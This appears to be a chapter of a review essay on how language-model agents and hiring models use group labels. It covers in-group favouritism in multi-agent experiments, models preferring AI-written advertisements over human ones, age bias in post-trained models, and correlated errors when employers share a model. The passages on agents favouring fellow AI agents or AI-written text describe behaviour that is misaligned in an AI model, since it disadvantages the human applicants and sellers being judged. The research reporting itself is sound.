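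A more basic difficulty is that the bonus works only for groups that somebody has listed. The researchers knew the names of Toma City's four groups, but a model that learns from experience might start sorting people by tattoo, postcode or file format, and a bonus for hiring more Wekis would not correct that. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make a similar argument about their rowers, that it is unrealistic to expect designers to list and correct every possible source of bias. Choosing at random among qualified applicants in a small share of decisions would not require a list. It would reduce the reward somewhat when the system already knows who is best, but it would keep producing evidence about people the system would otherwise never choose.

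## How AI agents treat other AI agents with group labels

The language models in Toma City gave jobs to imaginary people, who never responded. Agents that work together judge each other, so a small difference in treatment could grow as they respond to one another. To test this, researchers have mostly used the minimal group method from psychology, sorting copies of one model into groups with meaningless names and checking whether the copies favour their own group, as people do.

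### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, divided 20 agents into ten Kappas and ten Tilons. In each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, respond neutrally, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. Each agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. Fixed rules updated these scores. For example, a compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral response changed nothing. Lee ran each version of the experiment 20 times for each of six fairly small open models.

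When agents could see the labels, all six models treated their own group better. By the end, agents trusted their own group more than the other by an average of 0.014 (OLMo 2) to 0.100 (Qwen3). They favoured their own group by being less friendly to the other group rather than attacking it. In two consecutive turns, for example, a Kappa agent that trusted both partners equally gave a Tilon a neutral greeting and a fellow Kappa a compliment. Criticism and gossip did not become more common, so an auditor who counted each type of action without checking who received it would miss the favouritism.

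The trust gap vanished when Lee hid the labels. Lee compares this to the finding that people discriminate only when a group is on their minds. But without labels, agents couldn't tell which group a partner belonged to, so they couldn't have favoured their own. A more informative test reduced the number of labels instead. In the main version, labels could appear 21 times per turn, because every name on the list of trust scores carried one. When Lee showed only the labels of the two agents in the encounter, between 34 and 80% of the effect remained.

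The trust gap was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects longer deployments to produce larger gaps. Lee may be right, but the scoring rules would make the gap grow even if the agents' behaviour never changed, because every extra compliment adds to the total. Each pair of agents also met only two or three times on average, which gave them very little experience on which to base expectations. The experiment shows a fairly steady preference for a shared label, but it doesn't show that agents became more prejudiced over time.

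In a repeat of the experiment, Lee recorded the private reason each agent gave for its action. When labels were visible, between 7 and 31% of the reasons mentioned Kappa or Tilon. One from Qwen3 began "Since we are from rival groups", although the prompt didn't describe the groups as rivals. The model had probably learned from human writing that groups with names tend to compete. If so, even an invented label brings in a general human idea about how groups behave.

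### When the other group is human

If AI agents favour their own kind, they could treat people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other.

When both groups consisted of AI agents, agents' choices shifted towards their own group. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the shift disappeared and agents chose options near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which holds the bias back. This is plausible because developers train models to be considerate towards people, but the comparison doesn't show why the bias disappeared. The result counts against the idea that agents automatically side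 with each other against humans.

### Reputations at work

Agents can also form expectations of each other without any labels. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace where agents known only by number received random tasks, learned everyone's results and discussed them. Every agent had an 80% chance of success at every task. Afterwards, the agents said which jobs suited which colleagues.

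Within a single run, the models often tied a particular agent very strongly to a particular job. Averaged over many runs, these associations almost evened out, so no agent's number gave it an advantage from the start. Chance early results and the conversations about them presumably decided which agent became the natural manager in each run, much as luck decided which group got the doctors' jobs in Toma City. When the researchers replaced the numbers with short descriptions of people, the associations no longer evened out. For example, the models repeatedly linked a 28-year-old man with glasses to the job of data scientist.

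The associations were stronger when an AI boss assigned the tasks. An index of how closely agents linked each other to roles averaged about 0.9 with a boss and 0.7 without one. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because agents have reason to connect a colleague with work the boss keeps giving it. Guo and Xu also had a language model check the logs for stereotypes. It found them in 99 to 100% of runs, so this test can't show much about what makes the problem better or worse.

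The expectations that Guo and Xu call stereotypes are reputations, because each is about a single agent, such as agent number 4. An expectation about that agent becomes a stereotype only if colleagues extend it to similar agents. An experiment needs both groups and individual histories to study whether they do.

### Points that cost nothing

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates the effect of a group label from the effect of agents' past experience. Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent has a log of what it gave and received, and of which group everyone belongs to. It then makes a series of separate decisions, some with the log and some without it.

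There are two versions of the task. In the costless version, the agent must give all ten points away, and the prompt says that it receives nothing either way. In the costly version, it can keep as many points as it likes. Favouritism is the number of points given to the member of the agent's own group minus the number given to the other candidate, so a 7–3 split scores 4. Chen then calculates

label effect = favouritism with labels − favouritism without labels, both with no log;

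history effect = favouritism with labels and a log − favouritism with labels only.

The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic, usually with eight societies for each model and condition. The table gives the results for seven of these models, in points.

| Model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
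|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When there was no cost, GPT-4.1-mini split the points almost entirely by label, and ten rounds of experience had almost no effect. With a cost, the label effect fell from 6.23 to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. The label effect fell in all twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large one. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly with and without the cost.

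Part of the explanation seems to be that models act out their group membership when they have nothing to lose by it. When Chen deleted only the sentence about receiving nothing, the share of 10–0 splits dropped from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points eliminated these splits. Lee's agents also lost nothing by giving a compliment. When Lee limited how often they could cooperate or offer an alliance, the trust gap shrank in all six models, although only slightly in some.

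However, the scores make the label effect seem to shrink more than it does, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give. In the costless version, a score of 6.23 means that GPT-4.1-mini gave about 81% of its points to its own group. If it kept about four points in the costly version, as it did in a related test, a score of 1.84 means that about 65% of the points it gave went to its own group. With a history log, most models kept fewer than three points, which would put that share between 78 and 89%. So history still matters, but for this model, the label alone may raise the share above an even split by about as much as history then adds.

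The history effect extended to newcomers about whom the agents had no individual evidence. With the log, GPT-4.1-mini favoured a newcomer with its own group's label over one with the other label by about 3.5 points more than without it. For most models, the effect grew with the number of rounds, although GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its ceiling after two rounds.

### Scripted histories

To find out what agents take from the log, Chen wrote the logs instead of letting the agents produce them. In one script each group favours itself, in another everyone splits evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, both groups favour themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group has always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the candidate from the other group has always given it 8 to 10. The agents then made the costly decision without seeing the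 candidates' group labels, though they could still look up the candidates' names in the log.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
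| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared when agents had seen even splits, and all 18 models favoured the other group when their own group had favoured it. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to favour whatever group an agent is in.

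Astra opened every live game by splitting its points evenly, so its log contained only even splits. When the log showed each group favouring itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points. It did so by 4.96 points when it saw only what others had done, but by 0.23 when it saw only its own past choices. A developer who tested Astra among copies of itself would conclude that it was impartial, and might not expect it to favour its own group among agents that favoured theirs.

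Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant. It followed its group when the group was generous to outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself.

### The individual's record

The last column of the table is the closest thing here to a test of a remedy. Ten rounds of consistent behaviour is strong evidence about an individual and should count for far more than a group label. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, but the four smallest still favoured the stingy member of their own group. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to neutral.

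The records helped less when the labels were displayed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o favoured the generous outsider when the labels were hidden, but leaned slightly towards the stingy insider when they were shown. A designer who wants agents to judge each other by their records should consider removing the group names as well as adding the records, at least for weaker models. The records in this experiment were unusually helpful because they showed how each candidate had treated the agent making the decision. An agent choosing a contractor would usually have to rely on how the contractor had treated somebody else.

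In another set of scripts, a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating. Almost every model then gave the cheater nothing, but 14 of 15 models changed their treatment of the rest of the group by less than a point. People can think less of a whole group because of one member's misconduct, and these agents mostly avoided that mistake.

Agents can still recognise each other when group labels are hidden. Agents that had played together kept favouring their own group after the labels were removed, but this favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models once Chen also gave the candidates new names. Chen presents this as a correction to Lee's claim that standard audits miss the bias. It corrects little, because Lee found no bias when labels were hidden and was describing audits that count actions without checking who received them.

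### Group identity or imitation?

Chen concludes that agents have no group identity of their own and simply conform to the behaviour they have observed. The scripts support the claim about conformity better than the claim about group identity.

Instead of conforming to their group, agents may be repaying whoever was generous to them. In the script where an agent's own group favours the other side, its fellow members have presumably been less generous to it, so repayment would also lead it to favour outsiders. To separate the two explanations, Chen tried a log that contained only the agent's own past choices, which gave it nothing to repay. Most of the OpenAI models still favoured their own group by 4.5 to 8.2 points. Repayment therefore can't be the full explanation, but an agent copying its own earlier choices is closer to consistency than to conformity.

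The favouritism in the live games must have started with the group labels, because the groups were otherwise identical at the beginning. The agents then copied the first unequal splits. A small label effect can therefore matter a great deal if it sets the pattern for later splits.

The agents also acted on their own membership. In another experiment, Chen moved them to a different group and had them divide points between two strangers, one with their old label and one with their new one. On 14 of 15 models, the agents favoured the stranger with the new label. They seem to have learned that members favour their own side and applied that rule to their new group, rather than merely memorising that Blues deserve more. Whether that counts as having a group identity depends partly on how the term is defined, because people also learn from their groups how members should behave.

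Experience can change how much an agent favours its own group. When two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds and the others went along, most models started keeping nearly all their points. A public reprimand from the rest of the group did the most to restore the favouritism. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points if nothing had been done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 if the offenders had returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen thinks the reprimand works because it shows the agent what the group approves of. It may also reassure the agent that the other members are not hostile.

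How far the conclusion applies depends on the model. GPT-4.1-mini illustrates the argument most clearly, but it is also one of the least reliable models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose reduced its history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. Nine of the stronger OpenAI models kept a history effect above two points with all four wordings. Chen ran fewer tests on the Claude models, too few to show whether rewording the instructions would change their results.

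### Believing the right group

Labels can also matter without any history when agents exchange answers instead of points. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. When the model was in Group Blue, this rose to 16.4% if the others were also Blue and fell to 4.2% if they were Green.

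Most of the effect therefore came from ignoring agents of the other colour. This helped here because those agents were always wrong, but the same habit would make an agent miss good advice from a group that was right. Models did not discount people in the same way. They followed a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate without labels. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents did not penalise humans.

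Averaged over three kinds of group label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. This rose to 21.4% when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer, although an agent weighing the evidence should then follow the majority less often.

Asking models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. With colour labels, they then followed their own group's wrong answer 8.0% of the time and the other group's 4.8%. This remedy is simple, but Soffer and colleagues point out that developers may save money by sending routine questions to smaller models that answer without reasoning.

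Bias in individual agents does not always divide a population along the same lines. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 simple agents that exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Even with no bias about labels, the agents split into two camps unrelated to the labels. When some agents were more tolerant of messages from their own group, the camps could come to match the groups, depending on how strong the bias was and how many agents shared it. Testing one agent at a time would therefore not show whether the camps would match the groups.

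### Writing style as a marker

Agents may also respond to a marker that nobody assigned. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two products based on their advertisements. Both advertisements described the same product, but a person wrote one and a model wrote the other.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results of the final version, which used five models as both writers and judges. All five picked the product with GPT-4's description 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The models did not noticeably prefer their own writing to other models'. The estimated difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the test would very probably have detected a difference of five points.

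The bias is less clear for scientific papers. In the first version of the study, human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts over the originals 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. All the models in the study are now old, and current ones may choose differently.

Laurito and colleagues describe the models' preference for AI writing as discrimination against humans, but they did not test whether the models recognised who had written what. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model could therefore prefer AI writing because it is predictable, without any belief about AI writers or their products, though the person whose advertisement loses is disadvantaged either way.

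Every marker in these experiments is text, and none of the agents had a face, body or clothes for the others to look at. The purple and teal rowers, who could see each other's colours, are a closer match to people judging strangers by appearance. Text is also easier to change than appearance. An operator can delete a group name from a prompt, and a seller can have a chatbot rewrite an advertisement. Laurito and colleagues worry that if AI buyers favour AI prose, sellers will in effect have to pay for a model to write their advertisements in order to take part in the market.

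## Whether AI systems would use such priors more efficiently than people

The four-step argument ends with the claim that AI systems may use visible features more efficiently than people do. "More efficiently" could mean that they judge faster or more cheaply, that their judgments are more accurate or more consistent, or that one system can judge many more people. A system can have some of these advantages without the others. For example, a hiring system used by many companies could quickly and consistently reject the wrong applicants.

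### Speed and cost

AI systems are certainly faster than people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had language models choose between two job applicants about 2.4 million times. This took roughly 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 28 choices per second. No recruiter could come close to that speed, though full résumés would take the models longer than the profiles used here, which listed little more than a job title, a degree and a few skills.

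AI systems are faster than people mainly at reading. People form an impression of a face within a tenth of a second, so a machine can't save much time on judging faces. Fast reading also weakens the case for using group priors to save effort, because a model that reads a whole application almost instantly saves very little by stopping at the name. The name may still influence the model because of its training.

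### Better evidence makes the group matter less

The two applicants both score 70 and come from groups that average 50 and 60. When the score has a reliability (γ) of 0.5, the best estimates of their skill are 60 and 65. If an AI system reads each applicant's full record and gets a signal of 70 with a reliability of 0.9, the estimates become 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 70 = 68 and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 69, so the gap shrinks from five points to one.

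The group averages also become less useful as γ rises. With the same spread of skill as before, knowing the correct averages lowers the mean squared error by about 6 when γ is 0.5, but only by about 0.2 when it is 0.9. So if AI systems turn out to judge strangers more accurately than people do, it will probably be because they need the prior less, rather than because they use it better. This depends on whether the record, such as a résumé, contains evidence of skill that a model can extract.

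Models' choices seem to depend more on qualifications after further training. Bone and colleagues tested ten models, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which its developer has trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. They measured how closely each applicant's job titles, degree and skills resembled the job advertisement. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Race, sex and age together explained about 1.5% for both. These results don't show that the choices were accurate, because resembling an advertisement is different from doing the job well, and the applicants were invented.

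*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models respond to how relevant a résumé is to the job, and finds no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. However, internal signals that influenced the models' hiring decisions did differ between groups, so equal hiring rates don't guarantee that a model processes everyone's record in the same way.

All this seems to conflict with the hiring game in Toma City, where Wu and colleagues found that newer and larger models sorted invented groups into different jobs more rigidly after a few early results. But those models saw only a group name for each applicant, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the group from a handful of hires. A stronger model draws firmer conclusions from the information it has, which helps when it has a detailed record but hurts when it has seen only a few hires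 that happened to go well. Wu and colleagues point out that the ability to generalise from a few examples, which makes models so useful, also leads them to stereotype.

A numerical example shows how both can be true of the same system. Suppose a few early failures lead a model to estimate that a group averages 50 when it averages 60. With no individual evidence, the model underrates members by ten points on average. With γ = 0.5 the average error is five points, and with γ = 0.9 it is one. The wrong estimate does little harm while the model has good individual records, but the ten-point error returns if they are removed.

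### Taking the evidence away

American "ban the box" policies show what human employers do when they lose some of their evidence about individual applicants. Many job applications used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. The policies make employers remove the box and ask later in the hiring process, so that people with records have a chance to make a good impression first. Supporters also hoped to reduce racial disparities, because black men are more likely to have a record.

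For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box policies took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name sounded black or white. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, employers that asked about records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without one.

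White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants at companies that asked about criminal records on job applications. After those companies had to remove the question, white applicants received 43% more. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, explain that employers now seemed to assume that no white applicant had a record. The callback rate for black applicants fell between the earlier rates for people with and without records, so black men with records received more callbacks than before, while those without records received fewer.

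This looks like statistical discrimination, because the same companies had made little distinction by race when they could see who had a criminal record. But they weren't very good at it. Some fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, instead of a high school diploma. J-PAL notes that a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet having one made no difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

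An AI system that had learned from accurate data might put more weight on the GED and less on race than people do. It would make fewer mistakes, but the people harmed by the remaining mistakes would then include GED holders who had never committed a crime.

It is less clear whether the change in callbacks affected who had a job. Doleac and Hansen compared places that adopted the policies at different times, using a national household survey from 2004 to 2014. After a policy took effect, black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed. Older black men without degrees became more likely to be employed, which suggests employers were avoiding people they thought might have a recent conviction rather than black workers in general.

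Later research has weakened the evidence for this result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the list of laws. The estimate from the original survey hardly changed, but a second, much larger survey showed no detectable effect, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain the difference. A Cato Institute brief by Robert Kaestner and Xufei Wang extended the data to 2019. In the years up to 2014, employment of young black men without degrees fell by 4% after the policies took effect, but in later years it rose by 3%. They conclude that the policies had no meaningful effect overall.

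Ban-the-box policies may not have helped people with criminal records much either. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined a Texas medical centre that voluntarily dropped its question about criminal records in 2014. The change had little or no association with how often people with records received conditional offers. The data did not include race, so the study could not test for racial discrimination.

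The callback experiment is still good evidence that employers rely more on race when they can't see a criminal record, because Agan and Starr assigned the names and convictions at random. But the result doesn't mean employers should go back to rejecting everyone who ticks the criminal-record box. The National Employment Law Project objects that critics are blaming the reform for employers' racial profiling. It wants employers who consider a record to look at how old the offence is, whether it relates to the job and whether the applicant has changed since, which would give them more evidence about each applicant than a ticked box does.

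Extra evidence can help a group even when people expect it to do harm. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Wozniak (2015), which found that black employment rose by 7 to 30% when employers required drug tests, apparently because applicants who didn't use drugs could now prove it. Many people had assumed the tests would hurt black applicants.

A developer who removes information from a hiring model to make it fairer runs the same risk as the lawmakers did. If the developer hides an applicant's record, the model loses evidence that could have overridden a racial prior. Hiding the applicant's race does remove the basis for that prior, at least if nothing else reveals the applicant's race.

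### Ten models with a similar bias

Consistency would be an advantage if a model always treated the same application the same way, but rewording the question or reordering the applicants can change a model's answer. Different models can also be consistent with each other, which is an advantage only if they are right.

Bone and colleagues tested ten models from providers including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. Each prompt described a job and two applicants from the same line of work. They gave one applicant eight combinations of name and graduation year, to suggest someone black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45, and kept the rest of the profile the same. Each of 76 occupations had ten pairs of applicants, and each model judged every version of each pair 20 times.

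The post-trained models tended to favour black, female and younger applicants. The most consistent change from the base models was a stronger preference for younger applicants, which appeared in eight of the ten models. On average, post-training lowered an older applicant's chance of selection by another 3.6 percentage points. In total, being older lowered an applicant's chance of selection by 1.2 to 12.7 points in the post-trained models.

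The research institute AllenAI publishes versions of its Olmo model from each stage of training, which helps show where the bias might come from. When Olmo learned from example answers, its age penalty doubled from about 5 to 10 points, and it also began to give more weight to qualifications. This is only one model, but many developers use the same public collections of example answers, which could explain why models from separate companies have a similar bias.

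Bone and colleagues also measured how many applicants were "systemically excluded", meaning that at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The rate was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. With the post-trained models, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

Much of this exclusion may be justified. One of the two applicants has to lose, so if all ten models always recognised the better one, half of the applicants would count as excluded. If each model chose independently at random, about 1% would. Most of the increase after post-training arose because the models agreed more about things other than race, sex and age, probably qualifications. The 5.6-point difference between older and younger applicants is harder to defend, because their profiles were otherwise the same.

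The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the task. When the post-trained models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, between 47% and 55% of each group counted as excluded, and older applicants again did worse. Post-training had lowered their ratings by only 0.075 points on average, a bias that would be easy to miss in an audit of a single model.

Human employers discriminate much less uniformly. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively black names lowered the chance of a reply by an average of 2.1 percentage points, but the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

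The results for sex varied even more. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant whom one company had treated unfairly might do better at another.

According to J-PAL, these companies contacted applicants over forty less often than younger ones by 0.6 points, a smaller age penalty than in any of the ten post-trained models. The comparison is rough because the models had to choose one of two people, so a slight preference could easily change the outcome, whereas a company can reply to both applicants or to neither.

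### When employers share a model

Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of unfairly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five unfairly reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same model and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is 20%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, all five employers would reject about three if they decided independently and 2,000 if they shared the model.

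In both cases, the average applicant is unfairly rejected by one of the five employers, so auditing each employer separately would show no difference between the two cases. With the shared model, 80% of applicants are never unfairly rejected, while the other 20% are unfairly rejected by all five employers.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated companies that used language models to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

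On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Better models should therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are more likely to affect the same people whichever model is used.

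Counting missed interviews can make a shared model look worse than it is, because companies still have jobs to fill. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, so half the applicants had to go without a job whatever the companies did. When companies shared a model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from.

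A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but about seven times as likely when companies ranked people at random. This helps applicants who don't have time to apply everywhere. But people whom the model ranks low would probably be passed over again in the next round of hiring, whereas a random ranking would give them another chance.

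The companies themselves did worst when they all shared one model, because they were less likely to hire the best applicants. They did best when they used the latest models from several providers. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

A bias in one widely used model is easier to find than biases in a thousand managers. Researchers can show a model eight versions of the same applicant, 20 times each, but a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. But testing each model separately isn't enough. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different companies' biases match, and suggest that companies train models on their own examples instead of the usual public ones.

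### Accurate averages and fair treatment

A correct group average improves predictions overall, but it can still be unfair to individuals. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose estimated skill is above 62, and consider only applicants whose true skill is 70. With γ = 0.5, she would hire about 34% of those from the group that averages 50 and 73% of those from the group that averages 60, even though they are equally able and the rejected applicants can't change the average of the group they were born into. With γ = 0.9, she would hire about 98% and 99%.

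The average may also be accurate only because employers' low expectations made it so, as in Coate and Loury's model. Using the average then punishes people for a problem employers helped create.

Under American law, an accurate group average generally doesn't excuse discrimination. As Kline and colleagues summarise it, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it illegal to discriminate by race, sex, colour, religion or national origin. In 1978, the Supreme Court applied Title VII to the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court ruled against the department because many women don't live longer than the average man. A separate law protects workers aged 40 and over, so an employer could not safely ignore the age bias in the ten models.

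Employers may also have to justify criteria that don't mention a group. Kaestner and Wang note that screening criteria must relate to the job and be consistent with business necessity. If a hiring model found a real pattern between postcodes and performance, that alone would not meet this standard.

An employer who ignores the group loses some accuracy, but she loses less as the individual evidence improves. If she uses the overall average of 55 for everyone, both applicants who score 70 get an estimate of 62.5 when γ is 0.5 and 68.5 when it is 0.9. The second estimate is only half a point away from those she would have made using the group averages. Deleting the group label isn't enough to make a model ignore the group, though, because it can often infer race from a name and age from a graduation year.
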